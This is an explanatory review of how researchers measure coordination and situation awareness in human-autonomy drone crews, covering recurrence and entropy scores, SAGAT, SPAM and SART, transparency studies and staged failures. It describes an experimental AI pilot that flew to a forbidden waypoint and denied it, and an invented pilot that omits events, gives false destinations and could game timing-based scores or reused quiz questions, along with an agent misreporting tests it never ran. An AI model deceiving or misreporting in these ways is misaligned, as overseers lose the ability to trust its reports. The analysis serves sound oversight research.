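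Now suppose that nobody writes in minute 6 either, or in an added minute 7. The three silent minutes match one another, so there are five recurrent points, four of which lie on lines, and determinism rises to 80 percent. The crew looks more predictable because it has stopped talking. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports the same effect in an example from the second experiment, where high determinism in the crew with the software pilot tended to come from times when all three members were silent. The score is the same whether the crew is silent because everyone knows what to do or because the photographer has given up on the pilot.

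### Predictable, unstable and in-between crews

In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2018) report that in the first experiment, crews told that their pilot was synthetic planned less and performed worse than crews who thought the pilot was a person in another location. They link the worse performance to the reduced planning, and conclude that merely believing the pilot was synthetic made it harder to plan and to anticipate what teammates needed.

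Crews with a supposedly synthetic pilot also communicated more predictably. In two example crews, determinism was 77.6 percent with a supposedly synthetic pilot and 46 percent with a pilot the crew took to be human. More predictable crews tended to handle targets less efficiently, especially in the supposedly synthetic group. Yet people in that group liked their pilot more and felt they had less work, so the crews that were doing worse would have scored higher on a satisfaction survey.

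Most people in the synthetic group later said they had suspected the pilot was human, so the safer conclusion is that telling people they have a synthetic teammate can change how they work with it, even if they are not fully convinced.

*Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* (2019) describes the crews in the second experiment as rigid with the software pilot, unstable with novice pilots, and metastable with the expert pilot, meaning fairly stable but able to change their pattern when needed. The expert's crews also performed best. Earlier work on all-human crews had assumed a straight-line relation between coordination and performance, but this study concludes that crews perform best when their coordination is between rigid and unstable.

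That conclusion makes sense for a drone crew, because a pilot who reports only at fixed intervals will report some surprises late, and a crew with no routine has to work out who needs which information at every target. But the expert's skill and script could also explain the better results, so the experiment can't show that the moderately regular rhythm caused them.

### How solid the percentages are

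The published percentages are less informative than they look, because each comes from one crew in one mission.

| Example crew | Determinism |
|---|---|
| First experiment, told the pilot was synthetic | 77.6% |
| First experiment, told the pilot was human | 46% |
| Second experiment, software pilot | 52% |
| Second experiment, novice pilot | 34% |
| Second experiment, expert pilot | 47% |
| Third experiment, high-performing crew | 48% in the 2019 summary, 56% in the 2021 paper |
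| Third experiment, low-performing crew | 54% in the 2019 summary, 51% in the 2021 paper |

There is no agreed level at which a crew becomes rigid. The summary treats 46 percent as relatively unpredictable in the first experiment and 47 percent as the favorable middle in the second.

The third experiment is harder to interpret. The 2019 summary reports lower determinism for the high-performing crew than for the low-performing crew, 48 percent against 54, but describes the high-performing crew's communication as "more rigid". By the paper's own definition, lower determinism means less rigid communication. Two years later, Demir and colleagues describe what appear to be the same two crews in the same mission. In both papers, the weaker crew's navigator took no part in dealing with a failure by the pilot, and its photographer did not respond properly to the cyberattack. But the later paper reports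 higher determinism for the better crew, 56 percent against 51. Neither paper explains the change, and a gap of five or six points between two crews could easily be chance.

The 2021 paper also analyzes all 22 crews, which is much better evidence than a pair of examples. Crews with more predictable communication recovered from more of the pilot's failures, while crews with moderately predictable communication recovered best from equipment failures. The recurrence measures accounted for 28 percent of the variation in recovery from pilot failures and 11 percent of the variation in recovery from equipment failures. These results may be weaker than they look, because the analysis treats repeated observations as independent. Its degrees of freedom imply 88 observations from only 22 crews.

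In that analysis, crews with a higher recurrence rate, which the researchers interpret as closer interaction, trusted the pilot more but recovered from fewer of its failures. The researchers think more communication did not help because it was inaccurate during those failures. The study can't show which came first, but it does not support the idea that steady communication with an AI protects people from its mistakes.

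### Do communication habits spread?

In its 2019 summary, the same research group argues that the habits of the pilot, whether human or synthetic, change how the other two crew members communicate and so affect the crew's performance. The group calls this entrainment and counts it among the most significant findings of the series. Lematta similarly suggests that a style of interaction may be contagious, since the software pilot did not anticipate what its partners needed and they seemed not to anticipate its needs either. Lematta compares this with a 2016 experiment by Chiou and Lee, in which people managing resources in a simulated hospital shared less with a software agent that shared less with them.

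Cooke and Myers expected something like this years before the software pilot flew with a crew, and they thought it would be useful. Human crews coordinate in very different ways, so a software pilot that constrained its teammates' behavior would make experiments easier to control.

The drone data are weaker evidence for contagion than the summary implies. The software pilot's partners may have been rigid because they wrote from templates, not because they picked up its habits. The joint score also includes the pilot's own row of ones and zeros. If the pilot writes every minute, its entry is always the same, so two minutes match whenever its partners' entries match. This tends to raise the crew's determinism even if the partners write as they would with any other pilot. To show that a habit has spread, researchers would need to score the navigator and photographer separately.

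The first experiment had no synthetic pilot, so it can't show that such a pilot's habits spread. The best evidence is the training experiment by Johnson and colleagues, though the slides may explain its result just as well as the pilot's example does. Contagion is still plausible, and it would matter for keeping people informed, because the partners of an uncommunicative AI might learn to ask it less.

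### Entropy and the moment a crew changes

Determinism gives one number for a whole mission, so it can't show when a crew changed its behavior. Entropy, a measure of variety, can do this if researchers calculate it over a short moving window. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, use a window of 120 seconds that moves forward one second at a time:

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all the states in the window)

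Here p is the share of the window that the crew spends in a given state, such as the navigator writing to the pilot while the photographer is silent. Entropy is zero if the crew stays in one state for the full two minutes, and 2 if it divides the time equally among four states. The researchers calculate entropy separately for messages, for the crew's controls and for the drone itself, and then for all three together. A rise means the crew or the machine is going through more varied states, which they call reorganization.

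In both their experiments, crews reorganized more during failures than in routine flight. How soon reorganization peaked was consistently related to how efficiently crews handled targets, but less consistently to whether they overcame a failure. The method also records how long a crew takes to start reorganizing, but this does not necessarily show how quickly the crew noticed the problem. The researchers wanted to calculate a reaction time for every failure, so they set the threshold for a reaction from the crew's behavior during that same failure. As a result, even a crew that notices nothing gets a reaction time.

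Entropy and determinism can give different results about which crews are flexible. In *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2018) measured entropy for the 30 crews of the second experiment. By this measure, the expert's crews reorganized their messages, controls and flying more, and the software pilot's crews reorganized all three less. The novices' crews, which had been the unstable ones in the recurrence analysis, reorganized their messages less but their controls and flying more. Both results can be right because the two measures use different time scales and define a pattern differently, but how flexible a crew appears depends on which measure a researcher chooses.

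*The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018) compares one high-performing and one low-performing crew from the third experiment and finds that the high-performing crew was more flexible, as measured by entropy. This result fits the group's general view better than the determinism figures do, but it again comes from only two crews.

### True and false messages at the same times

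None of these scores uses the content of the messages. In the 2023 paper, the researchers calculated entropy from the chat log using only the times when messages were sent and read. Including the drone and its controls adds information about what the pilot did, but the calculation does not compare this with what the pilot told its partners.

In the invented mission, Pilot A volunteers nine correct reports about events. If it sent nine false reports at the same moments instead, and its partners replied when they did before, the coordination score, determinism and message entropy would all stay the same. Correcting Pilot B's one false destination would not improve its scores either.

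False messages may change the timing of later messages. If the pilot announces one waypoint and visibly flies toward another, the navigator may send a burst of questions, which may raise entropy. If the navigator believes a false message, it causes no such burst, so the scores are most likely to miss misinformation when it succeeds.

The measure has a similar problem with omissions. Assume the invented mission lasts 40 minutes and Pilot B sends each of its 36 volunteered messages in a different minute. Its row has a 1 in at least 36 of the 40 minutes, so it looks like a very regular communicator. The three events it never mentions leave no gap in the record, because a routine remark about airspeed in those minutes would produce the same 1 as a warning.

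This becomes more serious if developers use the scores to train or steer an AI. *Prospects for Augmenting Team Interactions with Real-Time Coordination-Based Measures* describes efforts to give teams feedback on their coordination while they work. If the feedback favored a moderately predictable rhythm, Pilot B could produce one by sending some of its airspeed messages earlier and skipping others, without telling its partners about the three missing events.

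## Testing what the human partner knows

A chat log can show that a photographer opened a warning, but not whether she understood or believed it. The most direct way to find out is to ask her what is happening and check her answers against the facts. Researchers have tested the situation awareness of pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers and hospital staff this way. Many also ask people how aware they think they are, which is much easier.

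Most of the tests follow a model by the engineer Mica Endsley that divides situation awareness into three levels. Perception (level 1) is knowing that the drone is at 2,500 feet. Comprehension (level 2) is understanding that this is too low for the next photograph. Projection (level 3) is expecting the drone to leave the target before anyone can correct the altitude. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, call Endsley's model arguably the most frequently used in the field. Some critics think the levels oversimplify how people keep up with a changing situation.

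An AI can support one level and neglect the others. In the invented mission, Pilot B's airspeed messages help its partners with perception but leave them to work out whether the speed matters.

Before writing questions, researchers have to decide what someone in a given job needs to know. Green and colleagues recommend goal-directed task analysis, in which researchers interview experts about the job's goals, the decisions it involves and the information each decision requires. For the photographer, one goal is a sharp picture, one decision is whether to ask the pilot to climb, and the information includes the altitude and the time left over the target. The analysis takes a lot of work, and it limits what the test can detect. If nobody lists "whether the pilot has misread the waypoint", a photographer can be unaware of that mistake and still get full marks.

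### Three ways to ask

The three best-known methods differ mainly in when researchers ask their questions and whether the answers can be wrong. The sample questions here apply them to the drone crew.

| Method | When people answer | Sample question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique) | During an unexpected pause in the task | What is the drone's altitude? | Share of answers that are right |
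| SPAM (Situation Present Assessment Method) | While the task continues | Will the drone reach the next target within a minute? | Accuracy and time taken to answer |
| SART (Situation Awareness Rating Technique) | After the task | How much information did you gain about the situation, from 1 to 7? | Combined ratings |

In SAGAT, which Endsley developed, the experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participants can't predict, blanks their screens and asks about the current situation. The experimenter can check the answers against the simulator's data or the judgment of experts who know everything that happened. The method requires a task that can be paused, which rules out most real work. It also requires new questions for each job.

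SPAM asks questions while the task is running and the screens are on. The person first gets a prompt and can delay the question until they are ready. The idea is that a well-informed person may not remember the altitude but knows where to find it, so a quick correct answer is a sign of awareness. But a photographer asked about the destination might look in the pilot's messages, and if the pilot has announced a false one, she will quickly find the wrong answer.

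Questions asked during a task can also inform the person who answers them. If an experimenter asks whether the drone is still heading for H-area, the photographer may check its course for the first time in ten minutes. Her next answers will then be more accurate than if she had not been asked.

SART is easy to use because the same form works for almost any task, without a simulator or a list of correct answers. People fill it in after the task, so it doesn't interrupt them, but they have to remember how aware they were, and researchers can't tell from the form whether they were right.

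### How well the objective tests work

Endsley (2021) compared SAGAT with SPAM in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. In 85.5 percent of 152 studies, SAGAT detected the difference in awareness that researchers expected, while SPAM did so in only 64 percent. These figures appear in *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews that together cover at least 477 studies.

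SAGAT's figure rises to 94 percent among the 64 studies that used it as intended, which paused the task, had enough participants and analyzed each question or level separately. The 85.5 percent figure is probably fairer to compare with SPAM's, since the 94 percent excludes studies that used SAGAT badly.

In Endsley's review, asking questions during a task (SPAM) appeared more disruptive than pausing the task to ask them (SAGAT). SPAM hurt performance or increased workload in six of the 15 studies that checked, while SAGAT did neither in any of 11. One likely reason is that people have nothing else to do during a pause. SPAM scores also vary with workload, perhaps because people postpone questions until they are less busy. If so, the test misses the moments when they are most likely to lose track. However, Moens and colleagues cite one review that calls SAGAT intrusive and another that warns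 that freezing a scenario may change the awareness being measured.

Endsley found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which counts against the common objection that blanking the screens turns SAGAT into a memory test. There is less evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results. In one study of nursing students, a standard measure of agreement between questions ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 0.7 is a common minimum. Low agreement may be less of a problem for a knowledge test than for a personality questionnaire, because a photographer can know the altitude without knowing the next waypoint.

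Endsley has an obvious interest in SAGAT, and the review's method has drawn criticism. It counts a study as a success when the study finds the expected difference, which assumes that the expectation was right. Critics have also objected to using statistical significance to score and filter results. They recalculated and found that the filter had removed half of the reported effects and raised the average by 56 percent. Moens and colleagues still recommend SAGAT as current best practice, which seems reasonable given how little evidence supports most of the 38 tools they found. However, the percentages are better treated as a rough ranking than as error rates.

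None of these tests predicts performance very well. Across 678 results from 77 papers, the average correlation between measured awareness and performance was 0.26, or about 7 percent of the variation in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, describes the association as moderate. As Green and colleagues explain, awareness makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so better-informed partners may not get visibly better results in a short experiment.

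### Feeling informed and being informed

SART combines ten ratings in three groups: how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention the person had available, and how well they understood what was going on.

SART score = understanding − (attention demanded − attention supplied)

Two of the three groups are therefore about attention, and their ratings can dominate the score. *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior* reports scores for pilots with little flying experience, who flew a simulator with and without a second task. Their average SART score fell from 21.5 to 18.0 when they had the second task. Attention demanded rose from 6.30 to 10.73 and attention supplied from 17.69 to 19.28, while understanding did not change significantly (p = 0.054). By the formula, the two attention ratings account for about 2.8 of the 3.5 points lost, so the score fell mostly because the pilots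 were busier. Similarly, an AI that gives its partner less to do can get a better SART score without telling her anything more.

Endsley's other review, from 2020, compared self-ratings with SAGAT and SPAM. Some studies found moderate correlations between SART and the objective tests, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley argues that this is because self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. In one study that supports this explanation, people answered questions and said how confident they were. SART scores tended to be lower among people who answered more accurately and higher among those who were more confident.

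*Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness* found a similar gap among 40 hospital nurses who decide how urgently patients need care. Only four got all four parts of a SAGAT test right, and the average was 2.33 out of four, yet half said they were very or extremely confident. We can't tell from these totals whether the confident nurses were the ones who made the mistakes. Most of the nurses reached a level that the study counts as acceptable, but anyone relying on the confidence ratings alone would have thought the nurses knew much more than they did.

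Results also affect self-ratings. People may overrate their awareness after doing well at a task and underrate it after doing badly. If Pilot B's crew gets its photographs by luck, its members may remember having been well informed.

Even an honest and careful person is also limited in what she can report. When the photographer working with Pilot B rates her own knowledge, she can't account for the three events it never mentioned, because she doesn't know they happened. She does know that she received 36 messages, and one SART question is about the quantity of information.

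### When the questions miss the important fact

An objective test can also be a poor measure of what a person knows about an AI partner. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 people identify ships from a simulated aircraft while an automated pilot flew it. In one version, the pilot followed a fixed route, and the person had to redirect it around the weapons range of enemy ships. In the other, the pilot stayed out of range by itself.

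After each flight, the researchers tested people's awareness by asking a question about what had happened. The type of pilot made no difference when there were few ships, but when there were many, 70.3 percent of people passed with the simpler pilot and 44.4 percent with the one that avoided danger by itself. Green and colleagues describe a similar older result, in which people understood a situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none.

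The questions differed, which weakens the comparison. In the busy flights, a sample question for the simpler pilot was how many red targets had appeared, while one for the more capable pilot was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. The second may be harder, and a single question is a very small test. Eye tracking showed no significant difference in where people looked with the two pilots.

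The sample questions also omit whether the pilot was still avoiding red ships, which may have been the most important fact in the experiment. In a few flights with many ships, the software could not find a safe route, and the pilot flew into enemy range without warning anyone. People who did not notice and take over suffered damage. A person could have known exactly how many red ships there were and still missed this change. To test whether an AI keeps its partner informed, researchers need to ask about the AI's own condition as well as the world outside.

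Reading the AI's messages takes attention, so asking for more of them is only a partial solution. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that the awareness of people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task fell by about 20 percent as their workload rose.

### What an AI reveals about itself

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what an AI should tell its partner. Their model of transparency has three levels, which correspond to Endsley's levels of awareness:

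1. The AI's current actions and plans, such as "I am flying to H-area at 3,000 feet".
2. Its reasoning, such as "The navigator's altitude limit applies until we pass H-area".
3. The outcome it expects and how uncertain it is, such as "We should arrive in two minutes, but the wind may delay us".

Researchers have tested the model by varying how much of this information people see. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct several unmanned vehicles while a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Everyone completed three sets of eight missions. In one set they saw only the basic plans, in another they also saw the agent's reasoning, and in the third its predictions and uncertainty as well. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because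 of outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

People made better decisions about the plans when they saw more of this information. They also trusted the agent more and found it more usable, with no increase in workload or response time. This is good evidence that explanations can help people judge advice that is often wrong. It is less direct evidence of what people know, because a person can choose the right plan without understanding the whole situation. The experiment varied how much information the agent revealed but not whether it was true.

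Explanations can help even if the AI doesn't get better at conversation. Lakhmani (2019), in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, paired people with a simulated robot on a military search task. The robot explained its own decisions and, in some conditions, its prediction of what the person would decide. It either only gave information or also asked for it. People found the robots that asked questions more likeable, intelligent and lifelike but missed more targets when working with them, so a questionnaire about the robots would have favored the ones people did worse with. Answering the robot also reduced the number of targets people identified correctly, but only when the robot explained only its own decisions.

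Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, used a similar task to study a robot's communication style. Each of 32 participants watched the traffic outside a building while a robot searched inside. One part of the screen showed the robot's goal, priority and expected losses, and another showed the robot's estimate of the participant's. When the robot identified someone in the area, it asked whether its assessment was right, and a participant who said no could choose from a list of explanations. The robot used a dominant, precise "directive" style with some participants and a friendlier, more tactful "nondirective" style with the others.

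The number of tasks people had affected their performance more than the robot's style did. Style somewhat affected response times and workload, which Wright and colleagues think may be because the robot's feedback differed between styles. With only 32 people in two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but it gives no strong reason to expect that changing the robot's tone will keep people better informed.

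Wright and colleagues also describe a 2003 experiment by Fong and colleagues, in which people guided a robot through a congested area and could ask it about its status and progress, but nobody did. People thought they could tell how the robot was doing by watching it. When the researchers asked why they had stayed silent, however, some of their answers revealed misconceptions about how the robot worked, so their silence did not mean that they were well informed.

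Van de Merwe and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency. Overall, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to an AI's proposals or supervised its work. The results varied with the task, the type of AI and how well designers had built the information into the main display.

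That supports transparency as a design principle, but an AI can give false information at all three levels. If an AI pilot reports a false destination with a plausible reason and an arrival time, its partner will probably be more misled than by the destination alone, because the reason makes the error easier to believe.

### Rating the teammate and comparing two pictures

Questionnaires about AI teammates have recently improved. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two scales and tested them in three studies with 409 people, who played a cooperative card game, used a language model or worked with a decision-support system. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how capable and cooperative a partner seems during one task. It draws on eight qualities of a good teammate, including being open about its state and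 intentions, signaling problems and knowing its own limits. The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether the person feels they and the AI are working as a team.

Both scales distinguished between better and worse cooperation partners. Attig and colleagues state that the scales measure people's experience of cooperation, not its outcomes. The scales can therefore show whether people feel able to work with an AI, but they share a limitation with SART, because a person can judge whether an AI seems to signal problems but not whether it has signaled all of them.

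Other researchers want to compare the person's understanding of the task with the AI's. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what the person believes, what the machine's stored information represents, and whether the person and machine act compatibly. The distinction is useful because agreement in one of these respects doesn't guarantee agreement in the others. For example, a programmer and a coding agent may both have access to the same plan, but only the programmer knows that a meeting yesterday made half of it obsolete.

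One way to compare the pictures is to infer a person's beliefs from their actions. Seo and colleagues (2021), cited by Lindley and colleagues, did this in simulated healthcare scenarios using Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives. The method requires a model of the task and of how people with different beliefs would behave.

Suppose the drone has dropped to 2,500 feet and the photographer leaves her camera set for 3,000. The program starts with a 20 percent chance that she doesn't know about the drop. It assumes that 90 percent of people who don't know would leave the camera alone, compared with 10 percent of people who do. The new probability that she doesn't know is:

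(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.69

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the method's appeal. The pilot could send the photographer a reminder without interrupting her with a quiz. The method's main weakness is that the program assumes its own information is correct. If the drone is really at 3,000 feet and the pilot's software has the altitude wrong, the program will judge the photographer misinformed even though she has the correct altitude.

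Two teammates can agree perfectly and both be wrong, such as when they have the same wrong destination in mind, so any score of shared awareness has to take accuracy into account. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, studied human teams in a military rescue exercise and developed a way to measure how much awareness two team members share.

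Agreement may also not last. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, propose measuring whether a person and an AI agent expect the same things to happen next. But they warn that an agent can revise its plans as it works, and that "shared awareness may coexist with substantive loss of oversight". Their paper is a theoretical commentary with no data on how often this happens, but it suggests testing an overseer's knowledge several times during a long job, particularly after the agent changes its plan.

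### Scoring the invented mission

Suppose an experimenter pauses the invented mission several times and asks each pilot's photographer ten questions, one about each event she needed to know about. Pilot A's partner overlooks one message, so she gets nine right. Pilot B's partner reads and believes everything she is told. She gets six right, gives the false destination for the seventh, and answers the other three as if nothing had changed. Both photographers also say how confident they are in their answers.

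| Invented example | A's partner | B's partner |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, checked against the simulator | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average confidence | 80% | 90% |
| Confidence minus share of right answers | −10 points | +30 points |
| Right answers, checked against the pilot's own account | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Right answers on the six events that B reports correctly | 5 or 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

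Checking the partners' answers against the simulator's data ranks the two correctly, but ranking them by confidence reverses the order. Asking for both answers and confidence is more informative than asking for either alone, because a photographer who knows she is unsure of the destination can check it, whereas Pilot B's partner sees no need to. Fluent explanations could make her position worse if they raised her confidence from 90 to 95 percent and she still got only six answers right.

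The result reverses if the experimenter takes the correct answers from the pilot's own account. Pilot B's partner then gets full marks, because she believes the false destination it gave her and doesn't know about anything it left out. This mistake is unlikely in a simulator, where the drone's true position is always available, but much easier to make in an office. If a company quizzes its programmers using questions based on an AI agent's report, it tests only whether they understood the report, and a programmer can pass while believing that the agent ran tests it never ran.

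Pilot B can also do well if the test covers only what it reports. Good questions are hard to write, so researchers have a reason to reuse them, and developers who know the questions can build an AI that covers those six topics and little else. Researchers could make this harder by choosing questions at random from a long list that the developers haven't seen, or by asking an open question, such as what has changed since the last pause, although people still couldn't mention events they had never heard of.

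Ten questions is also a small sample. If each photographer's answers were independent, two equally well-informed photographers would score at least as far apart as nine and six about 30 percent of the time by chance. An experimenter would need more crews or more questions to be confident that Pilot A was the better informant.

The total also counts every mistake equally. If the message that Pilot A's partner overlooked was about a course toward enemy territory, her one error could do more harm than the other photographer's four combined. The total also doesn't show who was responsible for a mistake. Pilot A sent the message that its partner missed, so the remedy may be to make important messages stand out. Pilot B's partner didn't miss anything she was sent, so reading more carefully would not have raised her score.

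## Staging failures and false statements to see whether people notice

People also show what they know by how they respond when something goes wrong. In a staged failure, experimenters insert an event that a crew has to notice and handle within a time limit, then record whether it did. The drone researchers call such an event a roadblock. In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, a crew scores 1 for each roadblock it overcomes and 0 for each one it doesn't.

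Staging a failure avoids some drawbacks of quizzes, because nobody has to stop work and no question can alert the crew to the problem. But a score of 0 doesn't show whether the crew missed the problem or noticed it and couldn't fix it, and a score of 1 doesn't show how the crew found out.

### The case for scoring action instead of recall

Gorman, Cooke and Winner made the main argument for this kind of scoring in 2006, and Kim's *Team Situation Awareness in Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (2021) explains it clearly. When each person sees a different part of the situation, there may be no one who can recall all of it in a quiz. The situation also changes while people act on it, so what they notice depends partly on what they have just done. An unexpected event is therefore the best test of whether a crew is aware in the Cooke group's sense.

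Their method, Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST), divides the response to a roadblock into steps. Suppose the drone drifts off its route. The navigator notices (primary perception) and asks the pilot, who sees from the instruments that the heading is wrong (secondary perception). Together they work out that the drone is flying toward the wrong waypoint (coordinated perception), and the pilot turns while the navigator confirms the route (coordinated action).

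An observer ticks boxes for who noticed the roadblock first, who discussed it and who acted. The observer then compares the sheet with an ideal one, which has only the communication needed to solve the problem:

hit rate = ideal boxes ticked ÷ all ideal boxes

false alarm rate = other boxes ticked ÷ all other boxes

A hypothetical scoring sheet has nine boxes, three for each crew member. Ideally, the navigator notices the drift, the navigator and pilot discuss it, and the pilot acts, which makes four ticks. A crew that does all this but also draws the photographer into the discussion has a hit rate of 4 ÷ 4, or 100 percent, and a false alarm rate of 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent. The sheet doesn't record whether anyone told the truth, so if the pilot falsely assures the navigator that the course is right, the observer still ticks the box for discussion.

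Kim tested CAST against SAGAT, the quiz that researchers give during an unexpected pause. Twenty-two teams of three people directed simulated combat vehicles and faced 13 roadblocks. In one roadblock, a robotic vehicle lost vision during an evacuation and another vehicle had to lead it out. Teams with better quiz scores overcame more roadblocks (correlation of 0.56), but the CAST hit rate was almost unrelated to the share of roadblocks overcome (−0.07).

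This result is some evidence against the 2006 argument, because a test of what individuals knew predicted the teams' success better than a record of how they coordinated did. But this was a single small study, and average hit rates were between 85 and 94 percent, which left little variation to correlate with other measures.

### Roadblocks that crews missed or never met

People have to be able to notice a staged event. In the first drone experiment, Cooke and colleagues staged breakdowns in the chat between crew members, but the crews mostly didn't notice, and the researchers did not report the awareness scores. They blame text chat, in which people don't expect an instant answer, so a broken connection looks much like a teammate who is busy.

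In the second experiment, roadblocks included the sudden appearance of a new target. The odds of overcoming one were about 4.2 times as high for crews with the expert pilot as for crews with a novice. Odds are successes divided by failures, so if the novices' crews had overcome half their roadblocks, the expert's crews would have overcome about 81 percent. The software pilot's crews overcame somewhat fewer than the novices' crews, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.194).

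The comparison is not quite fair, because each roadblock began only when the drone reached a certain position. Slower crews therefore met fewer roadblocks, and the crews with the software pilot or a novice met fewer than those with the expert. It is hard to tell which crews this favors. A struggling crew's score may be too high because it never reached later roadblocks that it would have failed, or too low because it missed ones that it would have handled after more practice. The final analysis also seems to treat roadblocks that the same crew met as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

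Even a perfectly fair version of the test would be weak evidence about whether a pilot keeps its partners informed, because nobody depended on the pilot to reveal its own mistakes. A new target is news from outside the crew, though the expert's well-timed questions may have helped the others fit it in.

### When the pilot is the problem

The third experiment came closer to that. Cooke (2019) reports in *Human-Autonomy Teaming* that every mission from the second to the tenth had one display failure and one failure by the pilot, and that the tenth ended with the simulated cyberattack. The table combines this schedule with the rules and results that McNeese and colleagues report.

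| Staged failure | What happened | What the crew had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | The pilot's or photographer's screen lost information, such as the next waypoint or the time to the target | Share the missing facts and take a good photograph within 400 seconds | 65% |
| Pilot | The pilot misunderstood a waypoint or moved on before the photograph | Keep sending the pilot the correct information | 64% |
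| Attack | The pilot flew to a forbidden waypoint and denied it | Tell an outside intelligence contact | 41% |

Crews overcame display and pilot failures at nearly equal rates overall, but over the missions they got better at overcoming display failures and worse with pilot failures.

Demir and colleagues scored the same experiment by how long crews took to work out a response and carry it out, and found that crews coped better with display failures than with pilot failures. They suggest that display failures are more obvious, whereas people need longer to recognize that a pilot is behaving abnormally. They also suggest that crews may have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little, and so let the failure go on. Cooke similarly suggests that recovering from display failures requires coordination, while responding to pilot failures may have more to do with attitudes and trust.

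### The pilot that denied where it was going

The attack came in the last ten minutes of the last mission, which was also the busiest. To pass, the navigator or the photographer had to notice that the drone was off its route and send a chat message to an experimenter playing the role of "intelligence". The mission would then end early, and the crew would get credit for overcoming the attack.

The navigators had an unusual amount of help. During training, experimenters had pointed out this waypoint, said the crew should avoid it, and told the navigators to raise the alarm if the drone headed that way. Even so, only nine of the 22 crews (41 percent) passed.

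Those nine could catch the false statement because they didn't have to rely on the pilot to know where the drone was. The navigator had planned the route, and crew members could see the drone leaving it. Without that independent view, the pilot's denial would have been the only evidence about the destination, and being careful would not have improved a crew's chance of catching the false statement. The experimenters never combined the attack with a display failure, so the results don't show how crews would have done with a poorer view. A programmer who reads only an agent's summary of its work has less independent evidence than the navigator had.

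Some of the 13 crews that failed may not have believed the pilot. A crew member may have noticed the wrong course and argued with the pilot instead of contacting intelligence, or may have forgotten a warning from training a week or two earlier. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* leaves open whether the photographer in its low-performing example crew was unaware of the attack or failed to anticipate what teammates needed. Everyone in the high-performing crew wrote more during each failure, and the crew caught the attack.

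Each crew faced the attack only once, and nine successes out of 22 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23 to 61 percent, so the attack may not have been much harder than the other failures. A single trial also can't distinguish crews that reliably catch false statements from crews that happened to look at the right moment. The attack differed from the other failures in several ways at once: it was new to the crews, came at the end of a long day, and required a message to someone outside the crew.

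Most importantly, the experiment had no comparison group in which the pilot flew to the same waypoint and said nothing, or admitted where it was going. The 41 percent therefore does not measure how well the denial worked, because some crews might have missed the detour even without it.

### Trust fell, but recovery didn't improve

McNeese and colleagues gave the navigators and photographers a 25-question survey about trust after the fourth mission and again after the tenth. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. The paper defines 5 as "strongly disagree" in one place and "strongly agree" in another, and only the second definition fits its conclusion that trust fell. The overall difference between the two sessions was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051).

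Answers to individual questions suggest that people wanted to check on the pilot. They wished more strongly for a good way to keep an eye on it (4.18) than on their human teammate (3.30). They were also less comfortable giving it a critical task they couldn't monitor (2.67, compared with 3.63 for the teammate).

The second survey came after the attack, so the fall in trust could reflect the false destination, six more missions of ordinary mistakes, or both. Crews that never noticed the false destination had no reason to trust the pilot less because of it. Comparing their trust with that of the nine crews that raised the alarm might separate the two causes, but the paper groups crews by overall performance instead.

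Crews got worse at recovering from pilot failures as their trust in the pilot fell. This also fits poorly with the idea that they struggled mainly because they trusted the pilot too much, since recovery should then have improved. Perhaps crews stopped trusting the pilot without getting better at catching its mistakes, or grew tired of correcting it. The schedule may also have contributed, because the type of failure changed from mission to mission and the last mission was the busiest.

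The later training experiment by Johnson and colleagues is further evidence that a trust survey is a poor substitute for testing whether people catch an AI's errors. Teams that had learned about the pilot's shortcomings in advance reported steadier trust over time, but they performed no better than the control teams.

### Suspicion and missing alerts

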